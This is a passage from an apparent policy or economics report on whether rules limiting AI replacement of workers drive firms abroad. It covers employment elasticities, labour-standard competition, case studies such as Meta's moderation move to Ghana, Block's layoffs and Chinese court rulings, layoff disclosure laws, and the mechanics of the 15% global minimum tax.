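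The definition of relocation is another problem. A firm that opens a foreign affiliate but keeps its workers at home does not count as relocating, even if it does all its future hiring abroad. Dismissal rules make it expensive to cut staff whether or not the work goes abroad, so some of the measured effect may be slower job cuts at home, with just as much expansion abroad.

Even so, a government worried about relocation has some reason to prefer severance pay or long notice periods to an annual charge on employers. A firm can escape an annual charge by leaving, but it has to pay severance when it cuts the jobs. The insurer would owe that severance whether a foreign office or software took over the work. However, Olney's results suggest that new employers may avoid a country with such rules.

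### What a 5% rise in labour costs would do to jobs

Suppose a new law requires managers to check every schedule, rating and dismissal that software proposes, and this raises the insurer's labour costs by 5%, or €2.5 million a year. Economists measure how employment responds to such a change with an elasticity, the percentage change in jobs when wages rise by 1%.

Muendler and Becker (2009), in *Margins of Multinational Labor Substitution*, estimated elasticities for German manufacturing multinationals and their majority-owned foreign factories. They separate the decision to enter a region from the decision about how many people to employ there. The table shows what their estimates imply for a workforce of 1,000, using the journal version of the paper, which covers 1996 to 2001.

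| Where the jobs are | Elasticity | Jobs lost per 1,000 if labour costs rise by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| German parent companies | −0.31 | 15 |
| Western European affiliates, through entry decisions | −0.88 | 44 |
| Western European affiliates, through staffing decisions | −1.61 | 81 |
| Affiliates in rich countries overseas, through staffing decisions | −2.63 | 132 |

The two Western European figures overlap, so adding them would overstate the loss. The same 5% means a loss of about 15 jobs if the employer is a domestic parent company and several times as many if it is a foreign company's subsidiary. A country whose large employers are mostly foreign-owned has more reason to want its neighbours to adopt the same rule.

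*Location Choice and Employment Decisions* (Becker, Ekholm and colleagues, 2005) estimates that if the wage gap between Germany and Central and Eastern Europe widens by 1%, German parent companies employ 760 fewer people and their affiliates there employ 4,620 more. If the effect is proportional, a 5% wider gap means 3,800 fewer jobs at the parents and 23,100 more at the affiliates. The parents employed about 1.6 million people, so they would lose well under 1% of their jobs.

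Applying the elasticity of −0.31 to the same 1.6 million jobs gives a loss of about 25,000. The figures differ mainly because the larger one covers a rise in German wages relative to every other region, while the smaller one covers only competition from Central and Eastern Europe. German parent companies also compete for work with their affiliates in Western Europe, where Becker and colleagues found that jobs substitute for each other most readily. A treaty that covered only low-wage countries would miss much of this movement.

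In both studies, jobs abroad rise by more than jobs at home fall. Muendler and Becker suggest that workers in Central and Eastern Europe were less productive, so it took more of them to do the same work. A government that counts the jobs a multinational creates abroad will therefore overestimate how many jobs the home country has lost.

These calculations leave out some effects of a real rule. Muendler and Becker hold output constant in each location, so they do not count jobs that disappear because customers switch to a cheaper rival. They also hold buildings and machinery constant, which rules out replacing the handlers with software. They study wages, which a firm can compare across countries more easily than the cost of a law on algorithmic management.

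Services could respond more strongly than factories. Muendler and Becker found that manufacturers seldom enter or leave a region. Having an affiliate there two years earlier raises the probability of having one now by about 67 to 78 percentage points. A factory is expensive to build and hard to sell, which helps explain why firms stay. A call centre needs much less equipment, and a claims handler working from home needs little more than a computer. Language, licences and training still limit where this work can go. Services accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign employees of German and Swedish multinationals in the early 2000s, but Becker and colleagues estimated job effects for manufacturing only.

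### Whether governments copy weaker labour standards

Even if few firms move, governments may weaken their rules because they fear that firms will leave. This "race to the bottom" is the trap in the two-country game. Im and McLaren (2021) find that economic theory does not settle whether globalisation weakens labour rights, and they find no strong effect in their preliminary data.

Researchers usually test for a race to the bottom by checking whether a country's labour standards fall after standards fall elsewhere. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, did this for 135 countries over 17 years and found that standards move together. They measured standards with an index of 37 kinds of violation of collective rights, such as bans on strikes or attacks on union leaders, and gave more weight to countries with larger economies.

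Their 2011 draft, which covers 148 countries, estimates that if every other country's labour standards score fell by one point, a country would lower its own by 0.41 points. A fall of one standard deviation in the average score elsewhere leads to a 3.8% fall at home, or 5.1% in countries with weak standards. The response is clearer in enforcement than in the text of laws, which suggests that governments compete by ignoring violations. Countries that had ratified the ILO's conventions on union rights had better laws but worse practice. If governments treat rules on AI at work the same way, a treaty that harmonises only the wording of national laws could fail to reduce this competition.

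The main weakness is that the estimate changed sign when Davies and Vadlamannati allowed for a separate worldwide effect in each year, so that countries appeared to raise their standards when others lowered them. They argue that this reversal is an artefact of leaving each country out of its own comparison group. A country with high standards then automatically faces a lower average than one with low standards, and the yearly effects magnify this difference.

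The argument is sound, but it also shows how hard it is to tell from the data why standards fall. The same large economies dominate the average, so almost every country faces the same "rest of the world". If standards fall everywhere, governments may have copied each other, or something else may have affected them all. Davies and Vadlamannati include a steady time trend and point out that groups of countries with similar trends respond differently, which makes a common cause less likely but does not rule it out.

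Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, studied most of the world's countries over nearly three decades and found no evidence of a race to the bottom in labour practices. Earlier studies treated improvements and deteriorations in competitors' practices alike, but only a deterioration should set off a race, so they looked only at what happened after competitors' practices got worse. Earlier studies also defined competitors loosely, and one used product categories so broad that a country selling wooden goods could count as a close competitor of one selling steel. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi used narrower categories and took account of how much each country exports.

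This evidence is stronger than the earlier positive results, but it covers competition for export markets. A government that fears losing the insurer's call centre is competing for investment, which Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi did not test. They also distinguish a race to the bottom from a "regulatory chill", in which governments keep old rules but hesitate to adopt new ones. A chill is the more likely danger for AI, because most countries have few AI rules to weaken. It is also harder to detect, because an index of violations does not record laws that parliament never passed.

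Another limitation of the indices is that they measure collective rights, such as joining a union, while rules on AI at work mostly concern individual dismissals, pay and monitoring. Messerschmidt and Janz examined different kinds of labour rights separately in 75 developing countries between 1982 and 2010. More foreign investment was associated with better collective rights but weaker protection in areas that cost employers more, including dismissal. An average across all rights could therefore hide a decline in the ones most relevant to replacing workers.

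Trade can also raise labour standards. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, examined 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. On a scale from 0 to 28.5, a country's score for labour laws was about 0.3 points higher for each additional point in its export markets' average score three years earlier. They call this a "California effect", because California's strict limits on car emissions spread to other places that wanted to sell cars there. How much a country traded overall made no clear difference to its laws.

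The effect on what employers actually do is weaker, at about 0.13 points, and statistically significant only after three years. Most of the evidence comes from comparing different countries, and those that export to places with strong labour laws may differ from the rest in other ways. When Greenhill and colleagues compared each country with itself over time, they reported a significant effect in a model that leaves out income and population.

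The comparison with car emissions suggests that workplace AI rules would spread less easily. An importing country can test a car's exhaust, but it cannot tell from a settled insurance claim whether software dismissed the person who handled it. Greenhill and colleagues think that importing companies can do some of this checking by inspecting their suppliers, provided that activists and customers put pressure on them. Such pressure is more likely for a well-known clothing brand than for an insurer whose customers don't know where its claims handlers work.

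### Profits move further than plants and jobs

In *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023), Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimate that multinationals shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015, before the global minimum tax existed. They compared the ratio of profits to wages in foreign-owned and local firms. In low-tax countries, the ratio was about ten times as high in foreign-owned firms as in local ones, while in high-tax countries it was lower.

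The insurer's €40 million licence fee would produce this pattern. If ten people in a low-tax country manage the whole group's software, their office reports €4 million of profit per employee. Firms had mostly moved income to tax havens on paper. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman found that unusually large amounts of machinery do not explain the high profits there.

The method counts profits above the local norm as shifted, so the estimate is too high if some foreign-owned firms are really more productive than their local neighbours. Even half the estimate would far exceed the response of jobs at German parent companies, where a 5% rise in labour costs reduces employment by about 1.5%. The two figures measure different things, but together they support treating rules on profits and rules on jobs as separate problems.

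Taxes also affect real investment. In a widely cited 2003 review of earlier studies, Ruud de Mooij and Sjef Ederveen found that, in the median estimate, a tax rate one percentage point higher reduces foreign direct investment by 3.3%. The investment figures include takeovers and loans within corporate groups, so they overstate how much productive activity moves.

Profit shifting can also help keep jobs in a high-tax country, because it lowers the tax a firm actually pays there. Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato tested this in *Unintended Consequences of Eliminating Tax Havens* (2018), using the end of a tax break for American companies in Puerto Rico. Firms that lost the benefit reduced their investment in the United States by 38% and also cut jobs there. The tax break was unusual, and the companies that used it were not typical employers, but the result suggests that a government may not be able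 to stop profits from leaving without affecting jobs.

### Automating instead of moving

An employer facing higher labour costs can also stay where it is and buy machines. Giorgio Presidente's *Institutions, Holdup, and Automation* finds that countries with labour-friendly institutions invest more in industrial robots, especially in industries where firms cannot recover their investment if they leave. This fits the idea that firms automate instead of relocating, although these countries may also have other reasons to use robots, such as higher wages or a large car industry.

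Replacing cheap foreign labour with machines may bring production home. Astrid Krenz, Klaus Prettner and Holger Strulik tested this in *Robots, Reshoring, and the Lot of Low-Skilled Workers* (2021), using international data on trade between industries. One more robot per 1,000 workers is associated with a 3.5% increase in reshoring, meaning that manufacturers replace foreign inputs with domestic ones. The returning production did little for low-skilled workers, because robots did much of the work.

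Data on individual firms point the other way. Katherine Stapleton and Michael Webb followed Spanish manufacturers in *Automation, Trade and Multinational Activity* (2020) and found that those that adopted robots later imported more from lower-income countries and opened more affiliates there. One explanation is that robots made the firms more productive, so they grew and needed more supplies from everywhere. Both results can be true if robots bring some tasks home while the firms that use them expand abroad. But a government cannot count on automation to keep jobs in the country.

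A firm that buys robots for a factory has a reason to stay, but claims software does not tie the insurer to any country. Once the software works, the neighbouring country's lower wages no longer attract the insurer much, but that country's more lenient law may.

These incentives are very different for the insurer. Under the 5% rule, replacing the handlers saves €42.5 million a year instead of €40 million, which is unlikely to change anyone's decision. But if the strict country forbids the replacement and the neighbour allows it, moving the work saves €40 million a year instead of the €15 million that came from lower wages. The move would recover its €40 million in severance pay and set-up costs in a year.

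Manufacturing data from before generative AI contain few situations like this, because firms were usually choosing between more and less expensive workers. The data record headcounts, investment and machines, but not whether a manager or software decided who lost a job. The published elasticities are therefore most useful for rules that add a few per cent to labour costs, such as requiring human review of algorithmic management. They probably understate the incentive to leave under a ban on replacing workers, at least where the work can be moved abroad.

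## Observed cases of AI-related work, layoffs and companies moving

The statistical studies are mostly about factories. The evidence on content moderators, data labellers and call-centre staff consists of individual cases. Hardly any of these cases show a firm moving because of a rule on AI at work, and in most of them the firm also had other reasons to move.

### Content moderation in Kenya and Ghana

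Meta, the owner of Facebook, pays contractors to review violent and illegal posts, and the reviewers' decisions also help train its automatic filters. From 2019, the contractor Sama did this work in Nairobi. In May 2022, a former moderator, Daniel Motaung, sued both companies. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Motaung accused them of neglecting moderators' mental health and not fully telling recruits what they would have to watch.

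In January 2023 Sama announced that it would close the operation and lay off 260 moderators. Forty-three of them sued, claiming that they had lost their jobs for organising a union and that Majorel, Meta's next contractor, had blacklisted them, according to MyJoyOnline. In March a Kenyan court temporarily barred Sama from dismissing the moderators and Meta from hiring a new contractor, TechCabal's *Majorel will lay off 200 employees* reports. Majorel then lost Meta's business and cut 200 jobs.

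Foxglove (2025), a British group that supports the moderators' lawsuits, writes that Meta left Kenya instead of obeying the court. Meta kept the new location secret, but in 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and the Guardian traced the work to Accra, Ghana, in an investigation summarised by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. About 150 moderators there worked for Teleperformance, a French company that bought Majorel in 2023, and reportedly had worse conditions than the moderators in Nairobi.

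The sequence of events suggests that Meta moved the work to escape the lawsuits, but other explanations are possible. Sama said it was closing the operation to focus on data labelling, so Meta needed a new contractor anyway. If the court had barred Meta from hiring one, sending the work abroad may have been the quickest way to keep moderating posts. TechCabal's *Meta to cut ties with its content moderators in Kenya* (2023) describes the court order as an instruction to drop both contractors, which contradicts the other accounts.

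Meta still faced legal problems in Kenya after leaving the country. In September 2024 an appeal court let 185 former moderators take their case to trial, according to a Foxglove statement listed by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Kenyan law still applied to the old dismissals, but it could not protect the new moderators in Accra. The claims rested on general employment law and constitutional rights, not on any rule about AI.

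The work of labelling data for AI systems can move even faster, because many labellers work from home through a website. In March 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, shut out workers in Kenya and several other countries without giving them a clear reason. Workers in Kenya had begun to organise the year before, but the platform also left countries where workers had not organised, so organising is at best a partial explanation.

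### Leaving a market or delaying a product

The clearest case of a company leaving a market after a rule on algorithmic management is the British delivery company Deliveroo's exit from Spain. Spain's Rider Law of 2021 presumes that delivery riders are employees and entitles their representatives to information about the algorithms that affect their work. Shortly before the law took effect, Deliveroo announced that it planned to leave, and it closed its Spanish business that November. But Spain accounted for less than 2% of the value of its orders, and Deliveroo said that competing for a leading position there would cost too much.

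Glovo, a rival based in Barcelona, had much more to lose by leaving Spain. It stayed and kept using self-employed riders despite heavy fines, then announced in December 2024 that it would employ them. Deliveroo's departure did not move deliveries beyond the law's reach either, since its customers could only switch to companies under the same law.

AI developers have more often delayed a product than left a market. The table lists four well-known cases.

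| Product | What the company did | Rule or regulator | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Blocked users in Italy in March 2023 | An order from the Italian privacy regulator | Returned after four weeks with new privacy controls |
| Bard (Google) | Left the EU out of its first launches in 2023 | Questions from the Irish privacy regulator | Launched in the EU that July |
| Apple Intelligence | Announced in June 2024 that EU iPhones would not get it that year | The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law | Reached EU iPhones in spring 2025 |
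| Llama models that process images (Meta) | Withheld them from the EU in July 2024 | Meta cited unpredictable regulation | The 2025 licence still excluded companies based in the EU |

Regulation was not always the only cause. Apple Intelligence initially worked only in English and reached EU iPhones in the same update that added French, German, Italian and Spanish. None of the four disputes concerned labour rules. A missing product may slow automation for a while, but an employer can usually buy a similar one from another supplier.

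### What companies did after threatening to leave

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects statements in which AI companies and politicians present regulation as a handicap in a race between countries. Most of the statements are warnings that China will win, not that companies will leave. In submissions to the US government in March 2025, OpenAI described the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

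Abiri also cites OpenAI's threat to leave the EU. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating there if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Altman withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI announced a Dublin office later that year. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and OpenAI still operates there.

The threat may have been a bluff, but it may also have worked. Altman objected to a draft that could have treated general-purpose models as high-risk systems, and the final Act gave most of them lighter duties. Uber and Lyft similarly threatened to leave Minneapolis in 2024 over a minimum pay rate for drivers. They stayed after Minnesota replaced the city's rate with a lower one. Counting only the companies that leave therefore misses cases where governments weakened rules to keep companies from leaving.

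Abiri argues that investment flows towards regulated markets. But rich countries tend to have both more regulation and more customers, so investment there does not show that companies like the rules. The article is also about national security and AI developers, whose reasons for moving differ from those of an employer with a call centre.

Cases like these cannot show how often firms leave, because a departure is much more likely to make the news than a decision to stay. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 firms covered by a rule leave. If newspapers report half of the departures but only one in a hundred decisions to stay, readers will see about ten of each, although only 2% of the firms left. Some moves also go unnoticed, as Meta's move to Accra did for months.

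### Call centres and software work in India and the Philippines

AI may also replace work that firms in richer countries have already moved abroad. Outsourcing companies in the Philippines employ about 1.8 million people, many of them in call centres, and India's technology industry employs more than 5 million. In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, announced about 12,000 job cuts, or 2% of its staff. Many commentators blamed AI, but the chief executive, K. Krithivasan, blamed a skills mismatch. Weak demand from foreign clients is another plausible cause.

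Lower wages give these workers some protection from automation. The insurer's software costs €10,000 a year per job, so it saves €40,000 on each claims handler at home but would save only €2,000 on a handler in Manila who cost €12,000. However, companies tend to offshore the tasks that are easiest to describe in a script, which are often also the easiest to automate.

Some companies have found that they automated too much. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, work it had largely outsourced. In 2025 it began recruiting people again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had gone too far in relying on the chatbot to cut costs (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*).

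A rule that covers only workplaces in Germany or the United States does not protect a call-centre worker in Manila. Philippine law explicitly allows employers to dismiss staff when installing labour-saving devices, provided they give a month's notice and generally at least a month's pay for each year of service. Stricter rules there might achieve little, because a foreign client can end its contract with the call centre and run the software itself. The call centre would then dismiss its staff for lack of business, and no employer in the Philippines would have decided to replace workers with software.

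### Block's layoffs and the reasons employers give

On 26 February 2026 Block, the American company that owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut about 4,000 of its more than 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI tools allowed smaller teams to work in a new way and that the company was not in trouble. Block's quarterly gross profit had risen by 24%. The share price rose by nearly 18% the next day, according to *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026).

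Block also had ordinary reasons to cut jobs. Its workforce had grown from 3,835 in 2019 to 12,430 in 2022, and its shares had fallen by 40% since early 2025 (Small, 2026, *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People, Blaming ‘AI Innovation.’ Critics Blame ‘AI-Washing.’*). DL News reports that Dorsey accepted that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic but said it had corrected this in mid-2024.

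Zamost (2026), a former head of communications, policy and people at Block, was not convinced that AI explained the company's job cuts. In *I Worked for Block. Its A.I. Job Cuts Aren’t What They Seem*, Zamost points out that Block shrank its policy team and eliminated diversity roles, which looks like normal cost-cutting. But Zamost thinks nobody, including Block, knows the true cause.

In August, Dorsey said that Block was developing and releasing products faster than before (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). This supports the AI explanation, but a company with too many managers and duplicate teams could also speed up after cutting them. To know how many jobs AI replaced, an investigator would have to know how many people Block would employ without it.

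Employers can benefit from blaming AI for layoffs. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a survey in which 59% of US hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounds better than financial trouble. In another survey, of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made them because of AI they were already using.

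AI can also lead to layoffs without doing the work of the people laid off. A company may cut staff to pay for AI systems, or because it has lost customers to a chatbot, as the homework-help company Chegg did. A law restricting replacement decisions would have to specify which of these cases it covered. If it penalised only layoffs that employers attributed to AI, employers could avoid the penalty by giving another reason.

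The most widely quoted count of AI-related job cuts depends on the reasons employers choose to give. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas found that US employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in 2026 by the end of November, or 21% of the total. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) gives the figure a year earlier as 54,694. Some of this rise may have occurred because employers have become more willing to mention AI.

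The count also leaves out jobs that employers never fill. When the New York Fed surveyed firms in its region in August 2025, very few reported layoffs caused by AI, but some had reduced hiring. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case against taking announcements like Block's at face value, but slower hiring can also be a form of replacement.

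### What disclosure rules have produced

In March 2025 New York became the first US state to ask employers about automation when they report large layoffs. A checkbox on the form asks whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and an employer that ticks it has to name the technology. By February 2026 the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none cited AI, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*

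The state's labour department later told Narayanan and Kapoor that by late May one company, the coffee maker Nespresso, had ticked the box. Its notice covered 46 workers, about 0.2% of the roughly 25,000 in the period they examined.

The low figure could mean that AI causes few mass layoffs, but the form has serious weaknesses. New York did not change the underlying law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, or whether AI must be the only cause (National Law Review, *New York WARN Act*, 2026). Employers also have more reason to mention AI to investors than to a labour department. Oracle, for example, stated in its annual report that its use of AI had reduced its workforce (quoted in Tech.co, *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*).

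Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to state in layoff notices whether AI or other technological change played a part. California will require employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. The law takes effect in July 2027 and leaves the 60-day notice period and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. California also passed a law that bans employers from relying on AI to decide to fire someone, as ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports.

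New York's legislature passed a broader bill in June 2026. It would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). These reports could reveal hiring cuts that layoff notices miss. Lawmakers were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to act on the bill in early September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

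Congress has not passed a federal rule. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and three members of the House introduced a version in June 2026. The bill would require businesses and the federal government to tell the Department of Labor when layoffs are linked to AI, Giella reports. Both versions were still pending on 3 December 2026 and will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January.

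Disclosure requirements give a firm little reason to relocate, because filling in a form costs far less than moving jobs, but they do not stop the firm from replacing workers.

### Chinese rulings on replacing workers with AI

Chinese courts and arbitrators have gone further, finding that replacement by AI is not enough to justify dismissal. In November 2022 a technology company in Hangzhou hired a man surnamed Zhou to check the output of language models for 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). When an AI system took over the work, the company offered him a lower position at about 15,000 yuan. He refused, and the company dismissed him with an offer of 311,695 yuan in severance, according to Newswav's *Chinese court rules AI no excuse to fire workers*.

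Zhou rejected the offer and went to arbitration. The panel ruled that the dismissal was unlawful, and a district court agreed. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld that decision in April 2026 and ordered the company to pay 260,000 yuan in further compensation, according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS).

The case depended on China's Labour Contract Law, which lets an employer dismiss a worker with notice if a major change in circumstances makes the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports that the appeal court found the company had not shown that it faced business difficulties or that the contract was impossible to continue. The lower court had decided that replacement by AI was not such a change, although a relocation or merger can be. A company may therefore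 find it easier to justify a dismissal when it moves its operations than when it automates the same job without moving.

Fortune (2026) reports that the ruling followed an earlier decision by another Chinese court. In a similar case from Beijing, published by the city's labour authorities in December 2025, a company dismissed a map-data collector surnamed Liu after switching to automated collection. The arbitrators held that adopting AI was the company's own business decision, not an outside event that made the contract impossible to carry out. They found the dismissal unlawful and awarded Liu compensation.

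These decisions do not ban replacing workers. Under a separate procedure in Chinese law, an employer can make collective redundancies after a major technological innovation if changing employees' contracts still leaves it with too many staff. The decisions also do not bind other courts as precedents do in England or the United States, though the authorities publish such cases as guidance.

The compensation is also affordable for a company that expects large savings. Zhou's 260,000 yuan was about 10.4 months of his original salary. If the insurer had to pay each of its 1,000 handlers the same share of their annual cost, it would owe about €43 million and recover this from its savings in 13 months. Workers can instead ask for their jobs back, which would restrain companies more if courts regularly ordered reinstatement.

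It is unclear whether any firm has moved work out of China because of these rulings. The Hangzhou decision is less than a year old, and a firm that wants to avoid similar claims has cheaper options than moving, such as hiring fewer permanent staff or negotiating departures.

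## The record of the global minimum tax

The 15% global minimum tax shows more than individual companies' moves do about whether countries could prevent relocation by acting together. It applies to profits, not jobs, but its designers also had to contend with countries that gain by staying out of an agreement. More than 135 countries and territories agreed on the tax in 2021, and the first began to apply it in 2024.

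### Who collects the top-up

The tax covers multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. A group adds up its profits and taxes separately for each country, and wherever it has paid less than 15% it owes a top-up. The model rules in the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2021) set the order in which governments can collect it:

1. The low-tax country can collect the top-up itself, through a domestic top-up tax.
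2. If it doesn't, the country of the group's parent company collects. If that country has not adopted the rule either, a country where the group has an intermediate holding company can do so.
3. If no parent company's country collects, other countries where the group operates divide the top-up among themselves, according to how many of the group's employees and how much of its physical property each of them has.

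Suppose a group makes a €100 million profit in a country that taxes it at 5%. Its payroll there is €20 million, and its buildings and equipment are worth €30 million. In the long run, the rules exempt profit equal to 5% of payroll and 5% of tangible assets, in this case €1 million and €1.5 million. On the remaining €97.5 million, the group owes the 10% needed to reach the 15% minimum, or €9.75 million. The table shows who gets the money, in millions of euros.

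| Who has adopted the rule | Group pays | Low-tax country gets | Other countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| The low-tax country | 14.75 | 14.75 | 0 |
| Only the parent company's country | 14.75 | 5 | 9.75 |
| Only other countries where the group operates | 14.75 | 5 | 9.75 |
| None of them | 5 | 5 | 0 |

As long as one of these countries has adopted the rule, the group pays the same amount of tax. The 5% rate no longer attracts it, and a low-tax country that stays out gives up €9.75 million a year without saving the group any tax. In the two-country game, the larger country had to pay the smaller one to join the agreement. The domestic top-up tax works like that payment, except that multinationals provide the money.

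No treaty obliges a country to adopt these rules. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), a package of changes to the tax, describes them as a common approach. Governments that choose to adopt them must apply them consistently, and all participants accept that others may apply them. Without this acceptance, a government could object when another country taxed its companies on profits made in a third country.

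The minimum tax doesn't cover groups below the revenue threshold, or large groups whose parent companies and operations are all in countries that stayed out. For up to five years, the third step also exempts groups that are starting to expand abroad, if they operate in no more than six countries and have at most €50 million of tangible assets outside their main country. An AI company that rented computing power from others could earn a lot abroad and still meet the asset limit.

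### What the tax costs an employer that replaces staff

If the group in the example cuts its payroll from €20 million to €5 million, its exempt profit falls from €2.5 million to €1.75 million. Its top-up tax rises by only €75,000, to €9.825 million.

Both exemptions start higher and decline to 5% by 2033. For financial years that begin in 2026, they are 9.4% of payroll and 7.4% of tangible assets. At those rates, the payroll cut raises the group's top-up by €141,000, from €9.59 million to about €9.73 million.

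These figures hold profit constant. If the €15 million saved on wages becomes profit, the group's total tax bill at the long-run rates rises from €14.75 million to about €17.1 million. The group keeps about €12.7 million of the saving, slightly less than it would keep under a 15% profits tax with no payroll exemption. The minimum tax therefore has almost no effect on the decision to replace staff.

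Machines can make up for the lost payroll exemption. If the group replaces €15 million of payroll with equipment that has a book value of €15 million, and keeps the equipment in the same country, its exempt profit is again €2.5 million. Servers and robots count towards the exemption, but software does not.

The minimum tax does more to discourage the insurer in the earlier example from moving its €40 million saving abroad. Suppose the insurer's group is large enough for the tax to apply, its home country taxes profits at 25%, and a subsidiary in a low-tax country pays 5%. Without the minimum tax, licensing the software from that subsidiary would cut the group's tax bill by €8 million a year. With it, the subsidiary would pay about 15%, so the tax bill would fall by only about €4 million.

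### Revenue and profit shifting

Ireland, where the standard corporate tax rate is 12.5%, has begun to collect large sums from the top-up tax. The model rules gave groups 18 months after their first year to file a return, so returns for 2024 were due in mid-2026. In July 2026 Ireland received about €1 billion from the top-up tax, out of €1.3 billion in corporation tax that month, according to The Currency's *The first €1bn in 15% tax from multinationals has landed*. Finance minister Simon Harris expects €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

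In November 2026 Ireland collected €10.8 billion in corporation tax. The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) attributes this partly to the minimum tax's top-up and partly to better earnings in the technology sector.

If the €3 billion in the long-term forecast came entirely from raising the rate from 12.5% to 15%, multinationals would be reporting €120 billion of profit a year in Ireland. The revenue goes to Ireland, not to the countries where these groups have customers or have laid off workers. If the insurer still moved its €40 million, the low-tax country would likewise collect about €6 million and the home government nothing.

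Revenue is also an ambiguous measure of success. If firms respond to the tax by reporting more profit at home, top-up receipts fall even though the policy is working. In 2024, before the US exemption, the OECD used a model to forecast that the tax would reduce profit shifting by about half and raise between $155 billion and $192 billion a year worldwide. Data from the first returns are still new. The countries behind the agreement have promised a review by 2029 to look for signs that groups are moving their parent companies or reporting more profit in low-tax countries that have no domestic top-up tax.

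Some governments have difficulty collecting the tax. Indonesia identified 22,662 taxpayers that appeared to fall under the rules, but only 25% had complied by late October 2026, according to CNN Indonesia's *DJP Catat 22 Ribu Wajib Pajak Masuk Cakupan Pajak Minimum Global* (2026). To reduce paperwork, governments have let multinational groups use a simpler calculation based on reports they already file, which a permanent simplified method will replace. Simpler rules make collection easier but may leave gaps that groups can exploit.

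### Low-tax countries that now charge 15%

The clearest sign that the order of collection works is that low-tax countries have adopted domestic top-up taxes. By January 2026, 46 countries and territories had adopted one, including most of those with low or no corporate tax, according to *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026), an analysis by the Brussels economics institute Bruegel.

The United Arab Emirates has had a domestic top-up tax since 2025 and issued a new regulation on it in August 2026 (The National, *UAE issues new regulation for top-up tax on large corporations*, 2026). Saudi Arabia plans to introduce one in January 2027 (Ata, *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027*, 2026). Once other countries could tax the same profits, these governments were better off collecting the money themselves, whether or not they agreed that low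 taxes were harmful.

A government could try to cheat by charging 15% and then returning the money to the companies that paid it. Other countries recognise a domestic top-up tax only if the government gives no benefits related to it and applies it to all multinationals alike. If a country loses this recognition, other governments can again collect the top-up on profits earned there, at least from non-American groups.

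### From low rates to credits and subsidies

A government that can no longer compete with low tax rates can still offer companies money. The original rules treated a refundable tax credit, which a company receives in cash if its tax bill is too small to use it all, as income rather than a tax cut. For example, a company might earn €100 million, pay €15 million in tax and get back €10 million. If the refund counted as a tax cut, the company's tax rate would be 5% and it would owe a top-up of about €10 million. Because the refund counts as income, the rate is 15 divided by 110, or 13.6%. Leaving aside the exemptions, the company owes a top-up of only €1.5 million and keeps €8.5 million of the refund.

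The January 2026 package extended favourable treatment to other incentives, such as non-refundable research credits, if a company earns them by spending money or producing goods in the country. The company can count them as tax paid, up to 5.5% of its payroll or its yearly depreciation on tangible assets, whichever is larger. It can instead choose a limit of 1% of the value of those assets.

This limit gives companies more reason to keep staff than the payroll exemption does. In the first example, a payroll of €20 million lets the group count up to €1.1 million of incentives. If it cuts its payroll to €5 million, the limit falls to €275,000, assuming depreciation is not unusually high and the group does not choose the limit based on assets. For a group that was using its full allowance, the cut adds about €877,000 to the top-up instead of €75,000. That is less than 6% of the €15 million it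 saves on wages. The limit also matters only in countries that offer such incentives, and governments could use those incentives to subsidise automation. Bloomberg Tax's *New OECD Rules Impact Tax Incentive Design for Global Businesses* notes that the limits make the rule less useful to companies with few assets or a small payroll.

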